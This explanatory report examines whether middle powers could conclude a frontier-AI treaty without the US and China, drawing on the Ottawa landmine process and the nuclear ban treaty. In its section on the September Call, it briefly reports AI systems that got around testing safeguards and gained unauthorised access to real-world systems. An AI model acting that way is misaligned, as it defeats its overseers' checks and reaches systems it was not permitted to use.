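# Could middle powers draft an AI agreement without the United States and China?

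## What would an AI agreement without the United States and China be, and how close is one?

An AI agreement without the United States and China would be a treaty on the most advanced AI systems that other countries negotiate and bring into force without waiting for either government's consent. No such treaty exists, and as of December 2026 nobody is negotiating the text of one. Instead, about two dozen states, including Canada, Germany, Norway, Finland and the Netherlands, have asked for tighter control of advanced AI through joint declarations, most of which were issued in the autumn of 2026.

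The states most likely to draft a treaty are middle powers, which have enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to shape international rules but not to impose them alone. Examples include Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries. The treaty would cover frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. That work needs compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run the models. Companies from the United States and China, the two superpowers, own most of the compute and build almost all of the frontier models, so a middle-power treaty would regulate work that its own members mostly do not do.

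That is the obvious objection, and it is serious. How much it weakens the idea depends on how a treaty can affect states that don't join.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for making treaties. It applies to written agreements between states under international law, whether they are called conventions, protocols, charters, pacts or something else.

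A few governments, called the core group, usually write the first draft of a treaty and then negotiate it with the other participating states. Adoption ends the negotiation and fixes the wording. At an international conference, the Convention's default is adoption by a two-thirds vote, but the states there can choose another method, and many UN forums work by consensus, which lets any participating state block a decision. Adoption does not bind any state, and for most treaties neither does signature, though a state that has signed must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. A state agrees to be bound when it ratifies, generally after a vote in its parliament. A state that never signed can agree to be bound later, by accession. The treaty enters into force, meaning it starts to bind its parties, when a condition in the text is met, typically a set number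 of ratifications.

A declaration skips nearly all of this. Leaders agree on a text and publish it, making a political commitment that no court will enforce. The difference lies in the wording rather than the rank of the signers, since a prime minister or foreign minister can also conclude a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice found that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because their wording created obligations, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude one.

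Careful governments now specify in the text whether a document is legally binding. British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Oslo on 12 November. They promised to explore cooperation on compute, military AI, the testing of advanced systems and international governance, but included a closing paragraph stating that the document "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

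### How a treaty can affect states outside it

The most important rule for a coalition of middle powers is Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party (a state that has not accepted the treaty as binding) without that state's consent. China acceded to the Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but the rule also holds as customary law. If Canada, Norway and forty other states banned the training of models above a certain size, a laboratory in California or Hangzhou could lawfully continue to train them.

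The laboratory might still feel the treaty, in one of four ways.

A treaty can change what governments, companies and the public regard as acceptable. A country outside the treaty may then give up a practice that it is still legally free to continue, because banks will not finance it or allies will not take part in it. Occasionally a treaty rule becomes customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty. This is unlikely for AI. In a 1969 dispute over the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice held that the state practice behind a new customary rule must include that of the states whose interests are specially affected, which in frontier AI are the United States and China.

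A state can make law for whatever operates or sells on its territory, and foreign owners have to obey it, so the state doesn't need their agreement. Meta, the American technology company, has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Canada could set conditions on what happens inside it. The parties to a treaty could agree to set the same conditions in all their countries, so that a company could not get looser terms from one by threatening to build in another.

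A treaty among middle powers could affect AI development inside the United States and China by controlling supplies. Frontier AI depends on products that very few firms make, and some of those firms are in middle powers. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial source of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A treaty could require its parties to withhold such goods or sell them only on certain conditions. If the Netherlands withheld ASML's machines under such a treaty, foreign buyers would face a shortage even if their own governments hadn't joined.

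Finally, a superpower may join later. A state that refused to take part in the drafting can accede to the finished text, perhaps after a change of government. It would have to accept terms that others had written, which appeals to the drafters but makes joining less attractive to the superpower.

Members give up little by trying to change norms or waiting for other states to join, but either approach may take decades. Conditions on data centres and exports could have an effect within months, and would invite retaliation for that reason. Governments don't need a treaty to impose these conditions, since any of them can license data centres and exports under its own law. But a treaty could assure each government that the others will act at the same time, so that no single host or supplier has to go first and face retaliation alone.

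### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

AI became a higher diplomatic priority in the summer of 2026. The heads of frontier AI companies sat with G7 leaders at Évian, and the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In early September, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, the state would have stepped in. Digi.no published the story under the headline *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), roughly "AI warnings have got Støre phoning abroad".

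The phone calls produced a text within days. On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders point to AI systems that have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They make three requests:

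1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
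3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The request to companies is odd because only a government can make a test mandatory, and most of the leading companies answer to a government that did not sign. The request to UN members comes closest to a treaty, since an institution with those powers would almost certainly need one. The joint text asks members only to "explore" such an institution, while Stubb, in his own remarks, urged them to act to create such bodies.

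Finland's president and prime minister both signed the statement, as did leaders or foreign ministers from Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The Finnish-language announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries, which matches the names. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The most likely explanation is that somebody counted Finland twice, since there are 21 names without von der Leyen. Another possibility is that one more country joined overnight, because the statement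 stayed open for endorsement.

The names missing from the first list are a better guide to the coalition's prospects than the total. Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as missing. South Korea was also missing, as was Sweden, the only one of the five Nordic states not on the list. Le Monde Informatique put France's absence in a headline, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The absence of Japan and South Korea weakens the coalition most. Their firms supply memory chips, materials and equipment that AI hardware depends on, so a coalition without them would have much less to withhold.

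### What the superpowers have said

President Donald Trump responded for the United States at the UN General Assembly the day after the launch. He said the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a Xinhua report in the Global Times. He said his government would encourage the technology instead of restraining it, but promised to watch it closely and to keep the American lead safely and responsibly. Because Trump was objecting to international control as such, a treaty without the United States would hardly escape his objection, especially if it set conditions on American companies abroad.

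China's stated position is more favourable to international rules, but no more favourable to an agreement limited to a small group of countries. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China backed discussions within the UN on an international institution for AI and asked for a larger voice for developing countries. It opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and barriers in the supply chain. Since 2025 it has also promoted an intergovernmental AI organisation of its own. China has signed non-binding texts before, including the closing statements of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Paris in February 2025. On paper, China could discuss the Call's proposal for a UN-based institution, but it has said it opposes the kind of agreement in which a few dozen states would ration chipmaking equipment.

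The heads of the leading American laboratories have also asked for international rules, but they want global ones. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a shared system for reporting incidents and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records no proposal from any of them that smaller states go ahead alone.

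### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks after the Call, on 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the September statement, it was signed by companies as well as governments, and it is longer and more specific.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

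On accountability, they promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, with independent external evaluation. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to have mechanisms that can shut a model down during training and internal use as well as after release. Governments promise less and only "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

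The last commitment concerns information. The signatories want rapid alerts and a common way of classifying incidents, and policy makers promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. They agree only to explore whether a standing mechanism for cooperation would help.

The Canadian and Dutch governments have published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society bodies, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and all the civil society bodies. Late signatures would explain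 the three extra governments, since the Canadian page describes the statement as open and still being updated. But the Dutch page dates all nine governments' signatures to 9 November, and press reports on the evening of the 10th still listed six. It is therefore safest to count six governments as original signatories, though the fullest official list has nine.

Even the wording varies between versions. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories want immediate results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The word "verification" is missing from that sentence in the Canadian version. The difference hardly matters in a press statement, but it would be a serious problem in a treaty, because verification is how parties find out whether the others are cheating. Treaty-makers avoid the problem by certifying one authentic text and appointing a depositary, a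 government or organisation that keeps the original and the official list of parties.

The Paris declaration went further than a treaty could by including companies, since only states and international organisations can be parties to a treaty. The American firms Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed although their government did not. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. It is unclear how much the companies' signatures are worth, because they promised to follow standards that national authorities set or recognise, and for an American laboratory the most important authority is in Washington. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. It contains no shared limit on risk, so two signatories could judge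 the same model differently and both keep their word.

### What the middle powers want

Canada has the most developed doctrine. At Davos in January 2026, its prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres). His method is "variable geometry", a different coalition for each problem. The Council on Foreign Relations describes three strands in Canadian AI policy: building computing capacity under Canadian control, passing laws against specific harms, and forming coalitions issue by issue. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, said Canada is building this capacity because it does not want to rely on US hyperscalers.

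Canadian diplomacy has got much further on control of one's own technology than on the separate aim of controlling frontier AI. Before the Canada-EU summit in Montréal on 30 October, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged the two sides to outline a Middle Power Charter. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, the Canadian business author Don Tapscott (2026) wanted the charter to cover AI governance, but conceded that middle powers "obviously cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop". He thought they could agree on principles, apply them to their own firms, license and inspect the most powerful systems, and use their combined influence to seek wider agreements.

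At their summit, Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future". Canada is to become the EU's first associate member, on terms the two sides have yet to work out, and it has joined the European supercomputing programme, which opens the JUPITER machine to Canadian researchers (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*, 2026). The leaders plan joint work on "trusted and sovereign" cloud and compute (European Council, *Joint Statement*, 2026). They also concluded negotiations on a digital trade agreement, which shows that these governments can write binding texts with each other, at least on digital trade.

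The Nordic leaders behind the Call want an international body, and Støre has said that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people keep control of them. Norway also wants its own options, and in March 2026 it signed a statement with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI. The Norwegian Government's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026) quotes its digitalisation minister on the need for "robust options" in language models. In the Norwegian Government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026), the two countries agreed to explore working together on frontier models with safety as a founding design principle. Middle powers that build frontier models would have more influence in a negotiation, but also more reason to resist strict limits.

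In his UN speech in September, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, raised a different worry, that AI's benefits could spread unevenly and deepen inequality. He offered to set up a global AI hub to bring together international organisations, development banks, industry and universities. Japan has long preferred voluntary codes. During its G7 presidency in 2023, it started the Hiroshima process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. If the Dutch list is right, Japan was willing to sign in Paris what it had not signed in September, and a text that involves companies and creates no new institution is closer to its usual approach.

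In November, both countries also signed a US-led declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The Norwegian Government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* lists both as members of Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative, along with Norway, Finland and Sweden.

Britain has a competing plan. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the British presidency of the G20. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews reported in *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) that the British government planned to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Because the United States and China are both members, governments that would rather not choose can keep believing, for at least another year, that a deal with everyone is possible.

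### What these texts lack

Neither the Call nor the Paris declaration legally binds any state. Parliaments have nothing to ratify, so the next government of Norway or Canada can drop the commitments without breaking an agreement or giving notice. There is also no treaty that the United States or China could join later.

The definitions are also missing. A treaty that restricted frontier models would have to define which models it covers, perhaps by their training compute or their results on dangerous tasks. The September signatories want states to convene when capabilities cross thresholds, but they name no threshold. The Paris signatories commit to evaluating frontier models but have not agreed on what counts as one or what should happen after a bad result. No inspector has the right to enter a facility anywhere, and a signatory that ignores its promises faces embarrassment at most.

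The two texts use only the softest of the four ways to affect a non-party, which is to change norms slowly. Neither commits any government to placing conditions on foreign-owned data centres or withholding chipmaking machines. The signatories have not given anyone a mandate to draft a stronger text, and neither existing text sets a date for treaty negotiations or names a government to host them.

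## How did the Ottawa Process produce a landmine ban without the major powers?

The closest precedent for a coalition agreement is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. It outlaws anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Canada and a handful of other governments took the treaty from a first conference to a signing ceremony in fourteen months, through a series of meetings outside the UN known as the Ottawa Process. The United States, Russia and China never joined. But 122 countries signed on 3 December 1997, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the treaty's main campaigners, and membership reached 166 in 2025. Since then five European countries have left.

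### The weak protocol and Axworthy's challenge

*Do Wishes Matter?* (Varda and Popadić, 2025) repeats an estimate that in the years after the Cold War landmines killed or injured as many as 300 people a week, most of them civilians. Governments first took the problem to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN forum that works by consensus and later hosted the talks on autonomous weapons. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with an amended protocol that still allowed anti-personnel mines, provided they contained enough metal for a detector to find them. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a permitted failure rate of 10%, and long-lived mines had to stay inside marked and guarded areas. States could put off the main technical requirements for nine years. Any participant could block a stronger text, so the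 protocol included only the restrictions that the least willing governments would accept.

About 40 governments already wanted a total ban, and Canada invited like-minded states to Ottawa that October to plan one. It circulated a draft declaration beforehand and limited full participation to governments that could endorse it. Fifty governments came as full participants and 24 as observers. The declaration was vague enough for the United States to qualify as a full participant.

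On the last day, 5 October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return to Ottawa by December 1997 to sign a treaty. He had warned hardly anyone. There was no agreed text, and no international body had given Canada a mandate to produce one. Several allies had expected an action plan and were annoyed by the deadline.

The deadline was useful because governments could judge the alternatives against it. In January 1997 President Bill Clinton's administration said it would pursue a ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that includes Russia and China and also works by consensus. The argument was reasonable, since a ban that covered the biggest stockpiles would be worth more than one that did not. But the Conference could not agree even to start negotiating on mines, so by the summer, governments that preferred it to the Ottawa Process were in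 practice choosing to have no treaty.

### From the Austrian draft to Oslo

A core group that included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland ran the process. Austria circulated a draft treaty before the end of 1996, so when 111 governments met in Vienna in February 1997, they could debate its wording rather than whether to have a treaty.

The April meeting in Bonn dealt with verification. Germany, the host, wanted an inspection system like those in most arms control treaties. Others saw the ban as humanitarian law, closer to the rules on poison gas or the treatment of prisoners, and feared that a long argument about inspectors would make them miss the deadline. The second group mostly won. The treaty requires annual reports and lets the parties send a fact-finding mission, but it has no standing inspectorate. Campaigners partly filled the gap with their own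 survey, but they rely on public information and have no right of entry.

In Brussels in June, 97 governments signed a declaration committing them to a total ban and to finishing the text in Oslo. Only governments that endorsed it could participate fully there. This requirement screened participants much better than the one Canada had used in Ottawa, because the declaration specified the outcome.

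Elections in May and June 1997 brought new parties to power in Britain and France, and both countries came to support the ban. Varda and Popadić list them among the "critical states" whose acceptance is especially important, because both had been large producers and users of mines. The treaty therefore went ahead without three major powers, but with the support of two permanent members of the UN Security Council and, eventually, every NATO member except the United States.

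The negotiation opened in Oslo on 1 September with nearly 90 full participants, and Jacob Selebi, a South African diplomat, chaired it. If the delegates could not agree, a two-thirds majority could decide, so a state that wanted an exception had to persuade governments that had publicly promised not to grant any. The delegates adopted the text on 18 September without a vote.

The treaty they adopted is short, and its ban is nearly absolute. Parties may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. They have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear mined land, though they may keep a small number of mines to train deminers. They cannot attach reservations, which are statements exempting a state from part of a treaty. Anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by hand remain legal.

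A total ban also saved time because the delegates at Oslo, unlike those at the CCW, did not have to negotiate metal content or failure rates. The public could easily understand what a government was promising, and the chair had a simple answer to anyone who asked for special treatment.

### What the United States asked for

The United States joined the process in August 1997, two weeks before Oslo, with a list of conditions. The main ones were:

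- an exception for Korea, where American and South Korean forces relied on mines to slow an invasion from the North;
- a delay, either by holding back entry into force until 60 states had ratified, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, or by letting each state postpone its main obligations for nine years;
- a right to withdraw when a state's supreme national interests were at stake, even during a war;
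- a changed definition, so that the small anti-personnel mines that American forces scatter around anti-tank mines to protect them would fall outside the ban.

The first of these would have let one country keep mines where it found them most useful, and many other participants also had borders to defend. Requiring all five permanent members to join before the treaty took effect would have given Russia and China a veto over a treaty they had stayed away from. The wartime exit was worse still, because it would have let countries leave the treaty when their armies were most likely to lay mines.

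The Americans had a fair complaint about the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The treaty permits anti-tank mines with built-in devices that explode when somebody tampers with them, and several European armies owned such mines. The American system used separate mines for a similar purpose, and the treaty bans those. Still, a separate mine that explodes when a person trips it is an anti-personnel mine on any ordinary reading.

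By the end, Washington was willing to give up the Korean exception in return for a nine-year delay. Selebi held up the conference for a day while Clinton telephoned other leaders. The calls didn't win enough votes, and on 17 September the United States withdrew its proposals and said it would not sign. The final text allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a state at war when the six months run out stays bound until the fighting ends.

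Because of the refusal, the United States kept its stockpile, now about 3 million mines, and the legal right to use, make and export them. It is harder to show that the refusal did any other harm. Russia, China, India and Pakistan had not offered to join on the American terms. A treaty with the exceptions would have been more like the CCW protocol, and Russia has mined large areas of Ukraine since 2022 despite being a party to that protocol. In a 2017 book, the political scientist Adam Bower considered what would have happened if the great powers had supported the treaty. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, he concluded that going ahead without them had not, on balance, hurt the effort to eliminate mines. The book came out eight years before the first party gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

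### Stockpiles, production, trade and casualties

The treaty has succeeded most clearly in getting its members to destroy their own mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts 94 parties that have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Only Greece and Ukraine still had stocks to destroy in 2025, and both had missed their deadlines by more than 15 years. Clearing mined land has been slower, and Landmine Monitor (2025) lists 31 parties that have finished since 1999. In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), an announcement by the British demining charity MAG.

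Estimated stockpiles among non-parties have also fallen, but nearly all of the drop comes from a revised estimate for China. In 1999 the campaign's researchers estimated that non-parties held about 160 million mines, and the total may now be under 50 million. The researchers had put China's stockpile at 110 million until China told them in 2014 that it had fewer than 5 million, and it is unclear how China arrived at that figure. Several non-parties have destroyed old stocks, but there is no good evidence that they destroyed anything like 110 million mines.

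Production fell more convincingly. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by 2025 the campaign listed only 12 as producers. None of the 12 had joined the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States had stopped production without joining. Open trade between governments practically ended. After the survey began in 1999, its researchers could not conclusively document any transfer between states until the United States announced a shipment to Ukraine in November 2024.

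Casualties are the most important measure and the hardest to interpret. An estimate of 300 victims a week in the early 1990s implies more than 15,000 a year. The campaign's recorded total had fallen below 4,000 by 2013, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the campaign counts individual reported cases and surely misses many. Recorded casualties have since risen, from 4,709 in 2022 to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, a five-year high, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) partly attributes the rise to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines.

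These totals include casualties from unexploded shells and other leftovers of war as well as mines. In 2024, improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups that no treaty binds, caused 2,077 casualties. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, more than three times as many as in 2020. More than half of that year's victims were in countries outside the treaty, including 2,029 in Myanmar. This suggests that the treaty did most for countries that were at peace and wanted to be rid of their mines.

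### Did the treaty change countries outside it?

Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* argues that the landmine ban changed the behaviour of states outside the treaty, including the United States. In his account, a treaty sets a public standard of acceptable conduct as well as recording what its members already want, and other governments have to answer to that standard whether or not they have signed. He calls landmines a hard case for this theory because the states outside the treaty include those with the strongest armies in the world. His earlier thesis, *Norm development without the great powers* (2012), draws the practical lesson that a strict treaty with gaps in its membership can do more for a norm than a weak one that the great powers accept from the start.

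The American record supported him for a long time. After the treaty came into force, the United States used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It produced no new ones and led the world in paying for demining (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Although the United States had refused to sign the treaty, in 2022 President Joe Biden's administration adopted its terms as policy everywhere except the Korean peninsula. It promised that, outside the peninsula, it would "not assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits, a phrase taken from the treaty's first article.

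Other non-parties also explained their position at the UN General Assembly in 2024, where Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea each said they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. The Assembly's annual resolution in favour of the treaty passed that year by 173 votes to 1, with 14 abstentions. Russia voted against it, and the United States abstained. Speeches are easy to make, however, and E-International Relations reports Bower's own warning that some non-parties use other legal forums to keep certain mines permissible.

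Timing is one of at least three reasons to give the treaty less credit. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines itself dates the collapse of the trade to the mid-1990s. The campaign against mines may have caused both the export bans and the treaty. The treaty didn't start the bans, though it could have made them last longer.

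Another explanation is that mines had become less useful, and an army with a substitute gives up little by not laying them. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that modern weapons could achieve the same effect or a stronger one, that mines did little against mechanised infantry, and that somebody would have to watch the minefields day and night. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. If officers in countries bordering Russia saw limited use for mines, an American army fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had even less reason to lay them.

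The third explanation, from Varda and Popadić, is that governments accept a humanitarian norm only until they believe it endangers national security. This fits well with the list of non-parties, which includes India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, and Israel and several of its neighbours. It fits American restraint less well, since the United States held back for decades from weapons that its own generals said they needed in Korea. The argument can also become circular if the only proof that a treaty threatens a country's security is that the country stayed out. Varda and Popadić suggest bringing the great powers in with a softer rule that bans only "dumb" mines, those that do not switch themselves off. The CCW protocol already does some of this, with the disappointing results described above.

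Bower is probably right about the direction of the effect but too optimistic about its strength. Public expectations did influence Washington; otherwise, successive administrations would not have borrowed the treaty's language. But American policy also changed with the presidency. The campaign took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after Donald Trump lifted the ban on production, and removed it again in 2022. Social pressure seems to have worked best when the American armed forces lost very little by giving up mines.

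### The withdrawals

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it riskier for neighbouring countries to give up landmines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty, saying that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armies needed freedom of choice. Finland followed in April, although its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

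As recently as December 2024, the head of Estonia's defence forces told a parliamentary committee that there was no military need to leave the mine ban treaty. Three months later, the ministers recommended leaving. All five departing countries had voted for the annual UN resolution on the treaty and condemned Russia's use of mines. So the low military value of mines and two decades of shared expectations did not keep these countries in the treaty once their politicians felt threatened. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they intend to start producing mines.

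The remaining parties did not punish the states that left. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret" and called the departures a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Three of the states that left, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, later signed the September 2026 Call on frontier AI. Evidently a government can sincerely support international restraint in one field and abandon it in another when it believes its survival is at stake.

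Ukraine cannot lawfully withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The justification in a draft Ukrainian law was that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can sometimes release a state from a treaty under the Vienna Convention. The campaigners reply that the ban applies "under any circumstances" and that its drafters had wars in mind. The other parties affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine formally remains a party, but the campaign's 2026 survey found that it had been using anti-personnel mines.

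American policy has moved in the same direction. Biden's government sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, despite its own 2022 policy, and at least 29 countries and the EU expressed concern. On 2 December 2025, Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded that policy. Abramson reports that Hegseth's memo lifts the geographic limits on use and lets combatant commanders decide where to deploy self-deactivating mines, which the treaty also bans.

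At the end of 2026 the treaty has 162 parties, down from a peak of 166. Five countries left, and Lebanon has since joined. The ban still covers more than four-fifths of the world's countries, but the treaty has lost members in the part of Europe where a land war seems most likely.

### What an AI process could copy

Almost all of the Ottawa procedure could be reused for an AI agreement. Any government could do what Axworthy did and name a date and a city for signing a treaty. A core group could write a draft before the first big meeting, adopt a two-thirds rule, and admit as full participants only those states that had endorsed the goal. That goal would have to be specific. Governments that wanted to weaken the treaty could endorse a general statement that frontier AI needs more control, just as the United States endorsed the first Ottawa declaration. The Brussels declaration was stricter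 because it committed its signatories to a result.

A simple prohibition would be harder to write for AI than for landmines. A mine that a victim sets off is the same in every country and will be the same in 20 years, but a limit on training compute or test results would need revising as the technology improved. Negotiators could easily end up arguing over percentages, as they did with the CCW protocol.

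The landmine ban's success also depended on the type of weapon. Its parties owned tens of millions of mines and had mines in their own soil, so they could save lives at home by complying, whatever the United States did. According to E-International Relations, Bower makes the related point that the ban needs little special help from great powers to function. Countries that build hardly any frontier models would have far less to destroy under an AI treaty.

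Weak verification was also tolerable for mines, because a country that hides a few thousand of them gains little over its neighbours. A country that secretly trained a much more capable model might gain a great deal, so the other parties would want inspectors before they gave anything up. Armies also had other ways to defend a border, whereas the United States and China see no ready substitute for frontier AI. The social pressure that Bower describes would therefore meet much stronger resistance than it did over landmines.

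## What has the nuclear ban treaty changed without any nuclear-armed state?

Britain, France and nearly all of NATO joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but none of the countries that would have to disarm has joined the nuclear ban treaty (the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons). The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have all refused. So have the umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons of their own but rely on an ally's for their defence. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists these as the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan. Nearly six years after the treaty took effect, there is no sign that any government has dismantled a warhead because of it. The treaty has had smaller effects, mostly on its own members and on investors.

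### From Oslo to a UN mandate

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. Its other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. By 2010, many of these parties thought the five were not meeting their obligation. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that could not start talks on mines, had not produced a treaty since 1996.

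In March 2013 Norway shifted the discussion of nuclear weapons from warhead numbers to humanitarian effects. It invited governments to Oslo to discuss what a nuclear explosion would do to people, hospitals and food supplies, and 127 attended. Mexico held a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014. Austria held the third in Vienna that December, with 158 governments, including for the first time the United States and Britain. Relief organisations told the delegates that nobody could adequately help the survivors of a nuclear attack on a city. The humanitarian focus gave countries without nuclear weapons a better claim to be heard. They had little to add to a discussion of how many warheads the United States and Russia should keep, but fallout and famine would reach them too.

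Austria pledged at the Vienna conference to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 governments eventually endorsed the pledge. In 2016 Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, with New Zealand among their most active supporters, proposed a General Assembly resolution to open negotiations. The six countries chose the Assembly because no state has a veto there. It passed the resolution on 23 December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

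In committee, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against the resolution, North Korea voted for it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Norway also voted against it, under a government that had taken office a few months after the Oslo conference. China then stayed away from the negotiations, as did the other nuclear-armed states, which is a reason not to read much into its milder language on AI governance.

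### Four weeks of negotiation

Unlike Canada in 1996, the nuclear ban's core group had a UN mandate, a secretariat, a conference hall and rules that let a two-thirds majority settle any disagreement. Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica chaired the talks, which opened in New York in March 2017. More than 120 governments took part. As the talks opened, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, led a protest by about 20 countries outside the hall.

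The negotiators had to choose between a complete plan for abolition, with timetables and inspectors for every stage, and a short treaty that banned the weapons at once and left most details of dismantling for later. A complete plan would have needed information about warheads and factories that only the nuclear-armed states had, and they were absent. The negotiators chose the short treaty and finished it in about four weeks of meetings.

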